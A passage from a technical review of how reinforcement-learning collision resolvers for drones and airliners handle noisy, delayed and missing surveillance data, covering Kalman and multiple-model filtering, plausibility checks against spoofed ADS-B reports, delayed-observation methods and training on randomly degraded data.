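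The March errors are also erratic because the adversary recalculates every direction each second. When a direction reverses, a drone appears to jump 120 metres along that axis, and the policy may order a drone to slow down and, a second later, to speed up. The July errors probably change smoothly, as the traffic does. If they mainly push two drones apart, the leading drone still appears to be ahead, and the policy can still determine which should reach the crossing first. The July policy also kept an average minimum separation of 250 metres, so an error of 120 metres along one axis would often use up only part of the margin.

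This may also explain why the March count stays low at first and then climbs. A drone needs about five successive orders to slow from cruising speed to its minimum. At a corruption probability of 0.25, the chance that five observations in a row are false is one in a thousand, and a true observation soon lets the policy correct a mistake. At 0.95, the chance is 77 per cent. The two studies may not disagree at the low end, since a rate of 0.19 would look like zero on a chart that extends to 18.

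These explanations are plausible, but neither paper tests them. The two experiments may also have differed in other ways. Zongo and Wei say they followed the March training method, but they don't say whether they used the same network. They report about 65 aircraft per episode, while the March paper gives no number, and more traffic would produce more NMACs. The March paper also doesn't specify whether two drones that stay within 100 metres for ten seconds count as one NMAC or ten. The observation includes each drone's distance to its destination, and neither paper lists an error bound for it. If that distance stayed exact in July, the policy could still have used it to predict which drone would arrive first.

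A few extra runs could settle much of this. They would test one frozen network on the same episodes against both adversaries, then repeat the test with the March adversary three separate times: without heading errors, with its directions held constant, and with random directions instead of those calculated from the critic. If errors of the same size in random directions caused few NMACs, the damage would come from targeting the network, and ordinary satellite errors would be much less of a worry than the figure of 18 suggests.

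Neither study includes a geometric resolver or a no-action run, so it isn't clear how bad 18 is. For a rough estimate, suppose the routes cross at right angles and every drone holds 20 m/s. Two drones then pass within 100 metres of each other if they reach the crossing less than 7.1 seconds apart. With 65 drones split evenly between the routes, and one entering each route every 60 seconds on average, about 8 pairs per episode would pass that close. With one entering every 30 seconds, the closest spacing allowed, there would be about 15, and the merge would add more. On these assumptions, the clean-trained policy at a corruption probability of 0.95 may have been no better than drones that ignored each other, whereas 0.67 would still be a large benefit.

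### Airliners

No published study appears to have tested an airliner policy trained on clean data with degraded surveillance data. The study by Badea and colleagues comes closest. They simulated 10 aircraft flying at 400 to 500 knots, with a 5 NM minimum separation and a decision every 5 seconds. At each step, the positions of surrounding aircraft could be wrong by up to 500 metres in any direction. In separate runs, each aircraft carried out its instructions up to 3 seconds late.

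| Errors | Losses of separation per episode |
|---|---|
| None | 0.52 |
| Position errors at half of steps, plus wind | 0.48 |
| Position errors at every step, plus wind | 0.79 |
| Delayed actions at half of steps | 0.78 |
| Delayed actions at every step | 0.83 |

The policy in each row was trained with that row's errors. The table therefore shows how well a policy can learn to handle errors, not how much they would degrade the performance of a policy trained on clean data. The position errors were also small for airliners, at about a twentieth of the separation minimum or less, and their effect cannot be separated from that of wind because the runs with position errors also included wind.

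The small improvement in the second row is 4 fewer losses of separation in 100 episodes. Badea and colleagues suggest that it may come from aircraft reacting earlier because others look closer than they are, but chance explains it just as well. The increases to 0.79 and 0.83 are too large to come from random differences in traffic. They might still come from random differences in training, as the paper does not report repeated training runs for each row.

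The simulated airliners also changed heading and speed instantly. A real airliner takes time to turn, which leaves less time to make up for a delay, so late actions could have a larger effect on it.

Some airliner studies that mention uncertainty do not test surveillance errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Path Stretch Vector Resolution in Dense Traffic* reports success rates of at least 95 per cent under low uncertainty and 87 per cent under medium uncertainty for a policy that advises controllers on detours. The uncertainty is in how aircraft carry out the manoeuvres, not in the policy's information about their positions.

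### Late reports

There appears to be no published test of a learned aircraft resolver in which late reports are the only error. The delayed actions in the airliner study are similar in that the manoeuvre responds to a situation up to 3 seconds old. But the policy still receives current positions at each decision, so it never has to combine a fresh report on one aircraft with an old one on another.

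Research on other machines suggests that a trained resolver would perform worse with delayed data. *CALF* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning over communication networks, reviews earlier work and finds that uncorrected latency severely degrades performance, while training with delays makes policies more robust. Latency is harmful partly because the policy cannot yet see the effects of its recent actions. If all of a delivery drone's data arrived five seconds late, including its own speed, the policy could order five successive speed reductions before the first one appeared in its observations. The drone would then have slowed to its minimum speed, even if one reduction had been enough.

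*A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (2026) tests delay alone on drones with a formula-based controller. It simulates 150 drones with delays of 1, 3 and 5 seconds. At each step, the controller calculates a movement that keeps a measure of safety, the control barrier function, from falling too quickly. In two of the three traffic patterns, the success rate fell only from about 96 per cent with a 1-second delay to just above 92 per cent with a 5-second delay. It fell much further in the third, where drones on two circles fly directly towards each other and have less time to react.

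A latency test for a neural resolver should include several traffic patterns, because an average over easy ones can hide a failure in a hard one. It should also run once with every position equally old and once with only the intruders' positions old. Mixing old and current positions can distort the calculated closest point of approach more than using equally old ones, but we don't know whether it also degrades a neural resolver's performance more.

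## Estimating current traffic from noisy, late and missing reports

A resolver needs an intruder's speed and direction. The simplest way to estimate them is to subtract one reported position from the next and divide by the time between them. For drones in the 30-metre accuracy class, each position has an error with a standard deviation of 12 metres on each axis. If the errors are independent, the difference between two positions has a standard deviation of 17 metres (12 × √2). Reports one second apart therefore give a velocity error of about 17 m/s, which would make a drone cruising at 20 m/s appear to fly backwards 12 per cent of the time.

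Using positions 10 seconds apart cuts the velocity error to 1.7 m/s, but gives the average velocity over those 10 seconds, which is wrong for a drone that has just turned. Persistent position errors affect the velocity estimate less, because subtracting one position from the other removes the error they share. If errors fade over a minute, reports one second apart give a velocity error of only 2.4 m/s. ADS-B messages also include a velocity, but a radar that measures distance and direction does not provide one.

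Some designers have fed reports to a network almost directly. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*, describe a learned resolver that Boeing demonstrated on a Cessna 208 in Washington State in 2021. They trained it on exact data, with one intruder that never reacts. It avoided the intruder and returned to its route in 98 per cent of more than 10,000 simulated encounters. On the aircraft, software took in ADS-B and GPS data, converted the coordinates and formatted the data for the network. The paper does not list a tracking filter among these steps.

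The system plans 20 waypoints, spaced 20 seconds apart, from one observation. An error of 1 m/s in the intruder's velocity therefore becomes an error of 400 metres in its predicted position by the end of the plan, unless a monitor requests a new plan. The paper leaves the flight data to a separate publication, so it does not show how much such errors mattered in flight.

### A Kalman filter, one report at a time

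The standard tracking filter is the Kalman filter. For each axis, it stores an estimated position and velocity, the variance of the error in each, and the covariance of the two errors, which measures how they vary together. Each new report updates all of these values.

Suppose a filter estimates that a drone is 100 metres along an axis and flying at 20 m/s, and the next report arrives one second later. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

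| Step | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Old estimate | 100 ± 10 m | 20 ± 5 m/s |
| Prediction for one second later | 120 ± 11.2 m | 20 ± 5.1 m/s |
| New report | 140 ± 12 m | None |
| New estimate | 129.3 ± 8.2 m | 21.9 ± 4.9 m/s |

The filter first predicts the drone's position by moving its estimated position 20 metres forward. The position variance becomes 10² + 5² + 0.5² = 125.25, where 5² comes from one second of velocity error and 0.5² allows for an unknown acceleration of 1 m/s².

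Next, it compares the prediction with the report. The difference is 20 metres. Engineers call this the innovation.

The filter then calculates the report's weight by dividing the prediction's variance by the sum of the prediction's and the report's variances, which gives 125.25/(125.25 + 144) = 0.47. The weight would be near 1 for a very precise report and near 0 for a very noisy one.

Finally, the filter adds 0.47 × 20 = 9.3 metres to the predicted position. It also corrects the velocity, although the report contained only a position, because a drone further ahead than predicted has probably been flying faster than estimated. The covariance between the predicted position and velocity is 25.5, so the velocity weight is 25.5/269.25 = 0.095, and the filter adds 0.095 × 20 = 1.9 m/s.

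As reports continue to arrive, the standard deviations of the position and velocity errors settle at 6.9 metres and 2.1 m/s. The velocity error is then about an eighth of the error from subtracting successive positions.

Designers choose which quantities the filter estimates and which measurements it uses. *Efficient estimation of probability of conflict between air traffic using Subset Simulation* (2016) estimates horizontal position, velocity and acceleration, six numbers in total, from position measurements alone. Including acceleration lets the filter follow a steady turn more closely, but it must estimate another quantity from the same noisy reports. If the aircraft broadcasts its velocity, the filter can use that as a second measurement, which reduces both the noise in the estimate and the delay in recognising a manoeuvre.

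### When smoothing hides a manoeuvre

If the filter allows for little unknown acceleration, it treats most of the difference between each report and the filter's prediction as noise, so its estimate changes slowly. A larger allowance lets it follow manoeuvres sooner, but also lets more of the noise into the estimate.

After four seconds of full braking from 20 m/s, a drone in the March 2026 study is flying at 9.7 m/s. The table shows what two filters would estimate from one-second position reports with a 12-metre error. The last column leaves out random noise to show only the lag.

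| Acceleration allowance | Position error, steady flight | Velocity error, steady flight | Estimated speed after braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 6.9 m | 2.1 m/s | 18.0 m/s |
| 5 m/s² | 9.3 m | 6.6 m/s | 14.6 m/s |

Neither filter's estimate has caught up with the intruder's slowdown. With the smaller allowance, the resolver would still treat the intruder as cruising even though it has already slowed to give way. The ownship might then slow down too, and both aircraft could reach the crossing at the same time.

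A common remedy is the interacting multiple model filter, which runs several filters with different motion models in parallel. It combines their estimates, giving more weight to the models whose predictions fit the latest reports, and allows for the chance that the aircraft switches from one kind of motion to another.

Suppose it gives the two filters in the table weights of 95 and 5 per cent, and a report then differs from both predictions by 40 metres. That difference is 3.3 times as probable under the larger allowance, so that filter's weight rises to 15 per cent. A second report with the same difference would raise it to 37 per cent and a third to 66 per cent, ignoring the chance of a switch between reports. Using multiple models shortens the lag, but distinguishing a manoeuvre from noise still takes several reports.

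The choice of filter may have affected safety in airliner collision avoidance. TCAS, the system airliners now carry, uses an alpha-beta filter, a simple tracker with fixed weights. Its successor, ACAS X, uses a modified Kalman filter with smaller tracking errors and less lag. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) examines simulated encounters that ended in a near mid-air collision under TCAS. In one, ACAS X alerted earlier and chose a better direction, and the paper suggests that its tracking may have been a key reason. The two systems also use different decision logic, so the comparison does not isolate the filter's effect.

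A filter can also underestimate its own error. The 6.9-metre figure is valid only if the error in each report is independent. If errors persist for a minute, averaging a few seconds of reports hardly reduces them, and the true position error stays close to 12 metres. An engineer can assume a larger measurement error, or have the filter estimate the persistent error, or bias, as a separate quantity. The second approach needs another data source, such as radar, to reveal a constant bias.

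### Using the uncertainty as well as the estimate

Most learned resolvers take a single estimated position and velocity for each intruder, so the network doesn't receive the filter's uncertainty about those estimates. Designers of airliner collision avoidance systems found a way to use that uncertainty.

Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, review the systems that regulators have accepted. The surveillance software forms a separate track from each source, such as transponder replies or ADS-B. ACAS X then matches tracks that belong to the same aircraft, by its identification code if there is one and by distance otherwise, and selects the best source. TCAS makes its decision from a single estimate. ACAS X instead uses a set of possible states with a weight for each, and chooses the action with the highest weighted average score:

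a* = argmax over a of Σ b(sᵢ) Q(sᵢ, a)

Here b(sᵢ) is the weight of possible state sᵢ, and Q(sᵢ, a) is the score of action a in that state.

For example, suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that an intruder will pass safely behind and a 30 per cent chance that it is on a collision course. Slowing down scores −1 in either case. Holding speed scores 0 if the intruder passes behind and −10 if it is on a collision course. A system that uses only the more likely state holds speed. Weighted by probability, holding speed scores −3 and slowing down −1, so a system that uses both states slows down.

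This method has also been combined with a neural network. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, chooses among five horizontal advisories: no alert, or a weak or strong turn to either side. The scores for these advisories came from a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for certified avionics. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a network to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space. The weighted states come from an unscented Kalman filter, a version of the Kalman filter for nonlinear relationships such as those between positions and angles. Correct rankings alone would not give correct averages over these states, so the network had to learn the scores accurately as well as the best action in each state.

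Julian and colleagues compared a neural network with a table in millions of simulated encounters with sensor noise. The network did better on most measures of safety and operation, and slightly worse on one. This is the closest published case of a tracking filter combined with a neural resolver, but the study does not measure how much the filter helped because it compared only the network and the table. The network also learned by copying scores that another program had calculated, rather than by reinforcement.

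A policy trained with PPO cannot use this average directly, because its critic scores states but not actions. Averaging the policy's action probabilities instead ignores how much worse a collision is than a needless delay. In the example above, a policy that always holds speed in the safe state and always slows down in the dangerous one would hold speed with a probability of 70 per cent. To account for the difference in harm, a designer would need a network that scores every action.

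Controllers that plan by optimisation can instead include the uncertainty in their constraints. In *Reference-Model-Guided Distributed MPC for UAV Swarm Formation Flying Under Switching Directed Graphs* (2026), the drones exchange only positions and velocities, not planned trajectories. Each drone predicts its neighbours' motion with a constant-velocity Kalman filter and includes the growing uncertainty in its collision-avoidance constraints. This tracking filter is designed to give the most accurate estimate, whereas Zongo and Wei's runtime filter deliberately gives the policy a pessimistic one.

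No published experiment appears to have counted a reinforcement-learning resolver's losses of separation with and without a tracking filter on the same degraded data. Such a test would be easy to run, because a filter's output has the same format as the exact states that a policy trained on clean data already accepts. The test should include drones that brake and turn, since a filter that works very well in steady flight can still give the policy misleading estimates when neighbouring drones manoeuvre.

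### Late reports and the actions taken since

A tracking filter can correct for latency if each report includes the time of measurement. It applies the report to its estimate for that time, then predicts forward to the present. If an older report arrives after a newer one, the filter can return to a stored estimate, insert the older report and repeat the later updates.

Prediction to the present assumes that the aircraft roughly kept its speed and heading. For the ownship, the resolver has better information, because it knows which manoeuvres it has ordered. Researchers in reinforcement learning use this in the delayed decision process. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an augmented state that combines the last observed state with every action whose effect the agent has not yet observed. If observations arrive Δ steps late, the augmented state at time t is

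x(t) = (s(t − Δ), a(t − Δ), …, a(t − 1)).

The drone in the previous section kept braking because its data arrived five seconds late. If the policy's input includes the drone's last observed speed of 20 m/s and two later reductions of 2.57 m/s each, the policy can learn to estimate the current speed as about 14.9 m/s and avoid repeating the order.

The augmented state, which combines the delayed observation with the actions taken since, restores the Markov condition. Starting from the observed state, each action in turn determines the probabilities for the next state, up to the present. This gives a belief, or probability distribution, over the current state. *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) gives the same construction and defines the reward as the average over this belief. Earlier observations add no information as long as the delay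 is fixed and known and the delayed observation was complete and exact. If positions are noisy, the policy still needs a filter or a memory.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* that, for a single agent, only the total delay in observing, computing and acting affects the decision. Two seconds of surveillance latency and a one-second autopilot response can therefore be treated as a three-second observation delay.

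This makes the input larger. With three actions, there are 243 possible sequences over five steps and 59,049 over ten. A network does not need to store each sequence separately, but learning what they all imply can take much more training.

### When delays vary and other aircraft act

When the delay varies, several reports may arrive together or out of order, and the number of actions since the last observation changes from step to step. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (2023) handles this by adding the number of steps since the last observation to the augmented state.

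Lee and colleagues' "conservative agent" instead makes the delay constant by holding every observation until the maximum possible delay has passed. They tested it on simulated robots with random delays of up to 5, 10 or 20 steps. A standard learning algorithm that ignored the delay did about as well as choosing actions at random. The conservative agent did better than all the alternatives, and almost exactly as well as it would have with a constant delay of the maximum length.

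This would waste a lot of good data in air traffic. In the late-reception model for drones described earlier, most messages arrive within 3 seconds. Holding all of them for 5 seconds would make every position 5 seconds old, and a few would still arrive too late. When messages carry reliable measurement times, extrapolating each position by its own age makes more sense.

The other aircraft are harder to account for, because the augmented state works only if it includes every action that affected the traffic, and the ownship has a record only of its own. In the March study, a drone that starts at 20 m/s and brakes or accelerates throughout a five-second delay can end up about 32 metres behind or ahead of its extrapolated position. If all the drones use the same policy, the ownship could run a copy to predict a neighbour's actions, but it would not have the observations the neighbour acted on.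 The observation in the study by Zongo and colleagues includes each intruder's previous action, but this would arrive with the same delay as the intruder's position.

Delays also differ between aircraft. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rainbow Delay Compensation*, define a decision process in which every observed object has its own delay distribution. A single observation may then combine the ownship's current state, one neighbour's position from a second ago and another's from three seconds ago. They argue that observation delays and action delays are no longer equivalent when several agents act independently, because each agent's actions affect what the others observe. A method that assumes a fixed delay and was tested on one robot may therefore fail in traffic.

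### When a report does not arrive

When an expected report is missing, the software can delete the aircraft from the traffic list, leave it at its last reported position, or "coast" the track, which means repeating the filter's prediction step without an update. The table compares these options for a drone at 20 m/s, using the settled filter with the 1 m/s² allowance.

| Treatment | After 5 s without a report | After 10 s without a report |
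|---|---|---|
| Delete the aircraft | Not in the list | Not in the list |
| Hold the last position | 100 m behind | 200 m behind |
| Coast the track | 95% radius of 42 m | 95% radius of 78 m |

Deleting an aircraft when its report is missing is the most dangerous choice in most cases, because the network then receives no input about it. When the next report arrives, the aircraft reappears at close range. Keeping the aircraft at its last reported position leaves it in the input but in the wrong place. If it is flying towards the ownship, it will appear further away than it is, and the error grows every second.

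Coasting is better for short gaps, but it is less accurate if the drone manoeuvres during the gap. If the drone begins braking to its minimum speed just as the reports stop, it will be 32 metres behind the coasted position after 5 seconds, which is still within the 95 per cent radius. After 10 seconds it will be about 95 metres behind, well outside the radius, which leaves little margin if the NMAC distance is 100 metres. Dropouts can also be more common during turns, so a filter that assumes gaps occur independently of turns will underestimate the error.

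A network cannot distinguish a coasted position from a fresh one without additional inputs. One is the report age, which corresponds to the step count in the theory of missing observations. Another is a validity flag, which is 1 when an aircraft's numbers come from a current report and 0 when they are predictions or placeholders. Without this flag, filling missing fields with zeros may create a false aircraft at the origin of the coordinate system. The filter's standard deviation is also useful, because a five-second-old position is more uncertain for a turning drone than for one in steady flight.

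Zongo and colleagues describe each aircraft with six numbers, none of which represents the data's age, validity or uncertainty. Adding these changes the network's input layer, so the policy needs retraining, and that training must include gaps in the reports. If every report is current, the age is always zero and the validity flag always one, so the network can't learn what other values mean.

The designer must also decide how long to coast a track when reports stop arriving. Once the uncertainty is as large as the separation minimum, the track can no longer be used to tell whether a path is clear, but deleting it would make the airspace look empty. According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS does not issue a manoeuvre when it is highly uncertain about an intruder's track. A separation system acts earlier than TCAS and has more options, such as slowing the aircraft, widening the minimum or alerting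 a controller.

### Networks with memory

A recurrent network can learn to do some of this estimation itself. It keeps a list of internal numbers, h, and updates them with every observation z:

h(k) = f(h(k − 1), z(k)).

The policy then chooses its action from h. In a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common design, trained parameters determine how much of the old memory to keep. This proportion resembles the weight in a Kalman filter, but the network learns it from examples, without an equation of motion.

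A recurrent network can learn patterns of motion that a constant-velocity model leaves out. For example, if drones usually slow down before a merge, it can predict the braking before it shows in the position reports. But it does not automatically produce a reliable measure of its uncertainty, and its estimates may be poor when the errors or the traffic differ from those in training. Training a recurrent policy on exact reports does not teach it to average them, because the latest report is always correct, so memory alone does not make the policy robust to noise.

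The most relevant experiments on delays come from games. Fu and colleagues trained a separate network, a "compensator", to reconstruct the current observation from recent observations, past actions and the delay of each observed object. They trained it by comparing its output with the true state in the simulator. One version, Flash, reconstructs the observation in a single calculation. The other, Echo, advances the delayed observation one step at a time, predicting three steps ahead for an object whose data are three steps old and leaving current data unchanged.

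They tested the method in simple pursuit and coordination tasks and in three StarCraft battles. Without compensation, delays reduced the win rate almost to zero in two of the battles. Compensation brought performance close to that of agents without delays in several settings. The full method also changes how the policy learns, but those changes alone were not enough in the harder tasks. Echo coped better than Flash with delays longer than those in training. Echo took about 0.02 seconds to reconstruct an observation with a six-step delay and Flash took 0.004 seconds, so either would be fast enough for a resolver that decides once a second. GRU compensators did worse overall than those based on the Transformer, an architecture that uses attention to process a whole sequence of observations.

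None of these tasks includes air traffic or measured surveillance delays, and losing a battle in a game is a very different failure from losing separation. Still, the experiments support reconstructing each intruder's state separately, using the age of its own report, instead of giving the policy one delay for the whole observation.

### Checking whether a report is plausible

The comparison step in a Kalman filter can also check for false reports. For the settled drone filter, the innovation has a standard deviation of 14.7 metres on each axis, so 99 per cent of correct reports should fall within 45 metres of the prediction. Software can reject any report farther away than that and coast the track. A sudden 60-metre shift on both axes, the largest the March adversary could make, would put the report 85 metres from the prediction, and the filter would normally reject it.

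At one report a second, this limit would reject a correct report from each aircraft about every 100 seconds, which does little harm. But a tight limit may also reject the first reports of a real, sharp turn. After several rejections in a row, the software has to check whether the aircraft really is somewhere else and, if so, start a new track there.

A ghost, which is a report of an aircraft that isn't there, has no earlier track to compare it with. A system can wait for several consistent reports before it adds a new aircraft to its list, but it then adds real aircraft later too. If it requires three reports at eight-second intervals, it adds an aircraft 16 seconds after the first report. Two airliners closing at 900 knots get 4 NM closer in that time.

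*On the Security of the Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Protocol* (2013) describes ground systems that use Kalman filters to check the positions and trajectory changes aircraft report. Another check compares an aircraft's motion with its broadcast intentions. The survey also notes that if an attacker changes the reported position slowly enough, the filter accepts the change as a real manoeuvre.

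For example, suppose the position reported to the drone filter drifts away from the true one at 2 m/s. The innovations caused by the drift peak at about 4 metres, far below the 45-metre limit, and shrink again as the filter adjusts its velocity estimate. Adding them up does not help much, because they total only about 29 metres before the filter has absorbed the drift, while random errors over a dozen reports give a sum with a standard deviation of about 50 metres. After 50 seconds, the reported position is 100 metres wrong, and every report has passed the check.

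Comparing position with reported velocity could reveal the drift if the attacker falsified only the position. After 20 seconds, the change in position would differ by 40 metres from what the reported velocity implied. If the attacker spoofs the satellite signals, however, the receiver may calculate both position and velocity from the same false signals, so the two will agree.

A second, independent source is a much stronger check, because it reveals the accumulated error however slowly it grew. If that source is radar, a sideways drift of 2 m/s would exceed two standard deviations of the radar's direction error after 45 seconds at 20 NM from the antenna, and after nearly 6 minutes at 150 NM. The accumulated error would still be small compared with a 5 NM separation minimum, so radar would normally reveal the drift before it endangered airliners. Drones flying 100 metres apart would need a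 far more precise source.

Multilateration can check the position an aircraft reports. Several ground stations record when the same transmission arrives, and the differences in arrival time determine where the transmitter is. The calculation does not use the reported position, so it can locate an aircraft whose satellite navigation is wrong, or show that signals apparently from an airliner come from an antenna on the ground. It needs several stations within range and accurate clocks, since a signal travels 30 metres in a timing error of just 100 nanoseconds. Small drones flying low among buildings may not be received by enough stations.

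Airliners can also check one another's position reports. Katz and colleagues note that a collision avoidance system must validate ADS-B data by interrogating the other aircraft's transponder before using the data. The time until the reply arrives gives an independent measure of distance, and a ghost aircraft that exists only as a broadcast sends no reply. The direction measured this way is much less accurate, and its errors persist from one reply to the next, so the check confirms distance better than position.

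### Consistency checks in front of a trained policy

In *Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies*, Rudzītis and Chiumento tested a consistency check on the data entering a learned policy, without changing the policy. The policy had been trained with perfect communication and flew three simulated drones in a V formation in two dimensions. The researchers recorded 100 normal episodes and fitted an anomaly detector to flag observations unlike those recorded. The detector's inputs include the change since the previous observation and whether a drone's movement matches its reported velocity. When the detector rejected a message, the software passed replacement data to the policy.

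They then corrupted some messages by adding random noise or a constant offset, or by repeating old data. Detection was almost perfect, with an F1 score of 0.999 (1 means no missed anomalies and no false alarms), but flying improved much less.

| Corruption | Reduction in formation error |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 9.5% |
| Constant offset | 6.8% |
| Frozen messages | 3.8% |
| Average | 6.8% |

Detecting a bad message does not recover the correct position, which may explain much of the gap between the two results. Some of the formation error probably also came from sources other than the messages, which no filter could remove. Many versions of the detector had the most trouble with frozen messages, because an old position still looks plausible when the formation changes slowly. If each message included its time of measurement, a simple age check would identify the frozen ones.

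Rudzītis and Chiumento compared two ways of replacing rejected data. Averaging recent observations reduced formation error 13 per cent more effectively than extrapolating from the last two trusted observations. This makes sense for a formation, because the drones' relative positions hardly change and averaging reduces noise. Extrapolating from two points has the same problem as subtracting two noisy positions to get a velocity.

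The ranking could easily reverse for crossing traffic. The average of the last five one-second positions is three seconds old. For a drone flying at 20 m/s, the estimate is therefore 60 metres behind the true position, more than half the 100-metre NMAC distance. A Kalman filter avoids both problems by estimating velocity from many reports and then extrapolating, but the study did not include one. The study also measured formation error rather than losses of separation, so its percentages cannot be used to predict how much a consistency check would help a conflict resolver.

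## Training on randomly degraded data

A tracking filter improves a policy's input but does not change the policy. A policy trained on clean data treats the filter's estimate as exact, because every position in its training data was exact. To change how the policy behaves, an engineer can train it in a simulator that produces faulty reports. This is a form of domain randomisation, in which the simulator varies some of its conditions at random and the policy has to learn actions that work across all of them.

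### One training episode

At the start of each episode, the program randomly sets how large the position errors will be, how slowly they change, how late reports arrive and how long reception gaps last. The policy then acts on degraded observations, while the simulator moves the aircraft and computes the reward from their true positions. If the reward came from reported positions, the policy would learn to keep the reported positions apart rather than the aircraft themselves. Two drones whose reports overstate their separation by 40 metres could pass 60 metres apart and incur no penalty under a 100-metre minimum.

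The critic can also receive the true state, because it is used only during training. Its estimates of future reward are then less noisy, so the policy learns faster which actions helped. This requires separate actor and critic networks, since shared layers would need the same input. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared learning methods on robots, road traffic and power grids in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two methods based on PPO coped better with observation errors than a third method. The researchers attribute this to a critic that has information from all agents.

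The program should draw satellite navigation error once for each aircraft, not once for each receiver, because an aircraft itself uses the same wrong position that it broadcasts to all its neighbours. It should draw reception gaps separately for each receiver, because one neighbour may receive a message that another misses. The table gives illustrative ranges for delivery drones in the 30-metre accuracy class, where σ is 12 metres.

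| Quantity | Drawn once for each | Range at the start | Final range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position error, σ on each axis | Aircraft | 0–3 m | 0–24 m |
| Time over which the error fades | Aircraft | 1 s to the whole flight | 1 s to the whole flight |
| Latency | Episode | 0–0.5 s | 0–3 s |
| Average length of a reception gap | Pair of aircraft | 0–1 s | 0–10 s |

The ranges start narrow because aircraft constantly lose separation under an untrained policy, and heavy noise makes it harder to tell which actions caused the losses. The policy may then learn to slow every aircraft all the time. The engineer widens the ranges whenever performance on the current ones stops improving.

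Some episodes, perhaps one in five, should use exact data throughout. They help keep the policy from becoming cautious when its data are good, and they show whether training on noise is making the policy worse in normal conditions.

Li and colleagues found that the network's robustness kept changing during training after ordinary performance had levelled off. Saving the version with the best combined score gave better results than saving the final one. An engineer who chooses a network this way needs new traffic and new errors for the final test, because the scores used to choose it will be too favourable.

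### Errors that last from one report to the next

The easiest error to program is a new random offset at every step. Badea and colleagues redrew each position offset every five seconds for their simulated airliners, but kept the wind constant throughout each episode. Many real position errors, like the simulated wind, persist from one step to the next.

The difference is large for a network with memory, which can average successive reports. For two drones in the 30-metre class with exact velocities, the relative position has an error of 17 metres across the line of motion. If the errors are independent, averaging ten reports taken one second apart, after allowing for the drones' movement, reduces this to 5.5 metres. If the errors instead fade over a minute, the average still has an error of 16.8 metres.

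If the network learned from independent errors to manoeuvre only when the chance of passing within 100 metres exceeded 1 per cent, it would not manoeuvre to avoid an intruder whose averaged reports gave a miss distance of 113 metres. But with the slowly fading errors, the true chance of passing within 100 metres would be about 22 per cent.

How long errors last also matters for networks without memory. When errors change every second, a report that makes a dangerous intruder look safe is usually followed by a better one before any harm occurs, so training rarely penalises the policy for relying on it. An error that lasts for most of an encounter keeps causing the same wrong decision until it is too late to recover. Training then penalises the policy, which learns to leave more room.

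Drawing separate errors for each receiver can also create encounters that would not arise from broadcast positions. Badea and colleagues suggest that position errors may have helped in head-on encounters by making the other aircraft appear slightly to one side, which makes it easier to choose a turn. With one error per broadcast, the two aircraft receive consistent relative positions, so if each appears to the other's left, both turn right and move apart. With separate errors, one aircraft would appear on the left and the other on the right in about half of exact head-on encounters, and both would then turn towards the same side of the track. The errors may have been unnecessary, since the policy had learned a strong preference for turning anticlockwise, and two aircraft that both turn left also avoid each other.

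### How much margin to leave

A policy that uses only the latest report z cannot know the true state s. The best it can do is choose the action with the highest average value over the states that fit the report:

a*(z) = argmax over a of E[Q(s, a) | z]

Q(s, a) is the expected total discounted reward after taking action a in state s. ACAS X calculates a similar average explicitly, using weights from its tracking software. With PPO, the network can approach the same choice by trial and error, without calculating any probabilities.

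Suppose the penalty is 1 point for a needless manoeuvre and 100 for an NMAC. A manoeuvre is then worthwhile when the chance of an NMAC is above 1 per cent. The table applies this threshold to two drones with the same accuracy class and a 100-metre NMAC distance. It assumes exact velocities, a manoeuvre that always works, and no prior reason to expect one miss distance more than another.

| Accuracy class (95% radius) | Relative position error (σ) | Manoeuvre if the reported miss distance is below |
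|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 1.7 m | 104 m |
| 10 m | 5.8 m | 113 m |
| 30 m | 17 m | 140 m |
| 0.05 NM | 53 m | 224 m |

The wider margin depends on both the errors and the rewards, so changing the penalty for an NMAC also changes the margin. A policy that does not receive the accuracy class has to use one margin for every drone, which will be too wide for good receivers and too narrow for poor ones. ADS-L messages include the class, so a designer can add it to the observation and train the policy on all the classes that will occur in use.

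Wider margins increase flight time and fuel use, as Badea and colleagues warn, but their results suggest that the increase can be small. With wind and position errors at every step, their 10 airliners took an average of 250.8 five-second steps to reach their targets, against 248.1 with exact data and no wind. That is about 13 seconds more in an episode of about 21 minutes, and the wind may account for some or all of it. As an alternative, Badea and colleagues propose a separate learned estimator that would give the policy better positions, so that it could keep its normal margins.

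Noise in training can also make the policy less sensitive to small changes in reported position. A network trained on clean data might instruct aircraft to slow down almost everywhere in a region but to speed up in a strip a few metres wide. With position errors of 12 metres, many aircraft reported inside the strip are actually outside it, and vice versa. Training then favours whichever action works best across the whole region, and the strip tends to disappear.

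Noisy reports can still move an observation back and forth across the boundaries between large regions. Including the ownship's previous action in the input helps, because the policy can learn to repeat that action unless the new report is clearly different. The drone policy of Zongo and colleagues has this input, which provides a small amount of memory but doesn't include where the intruder was a second earlier.

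### What noise in training cannot supply

However it is trained, a network can average only the reports it receives. In the example above, a policy that uses one report needs a manoeuvre threshold of 140 metres. If errors are independent, the threshold could fall to 123 metres with three reports, the number used in the vertiport policy of Waltz and colleagues, and to 113 metres with ten. If errors instead fade over a minute, ten reports lower the threshold only to 139 metres.

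Adding memory may therefore not help. Li and colleagues found no general advantage for recurrent networks across their tasks, but they trained all their models without disturbances, so the networks had no noisy reports to learn averaging from.

A constant bias is harder to handle, and memory does not remove it. Suppose an intruder is at position x and every report is wrong by b, so the policy always receives x + b. An intruder that is actually at x + b and reported without error produces the same inputs, so any policy must respond to both in the same way, whatever its size, memory or training. Training can only adjust the policy to how common and how large such biases usually are, so that it leaves enough room between aircraft.

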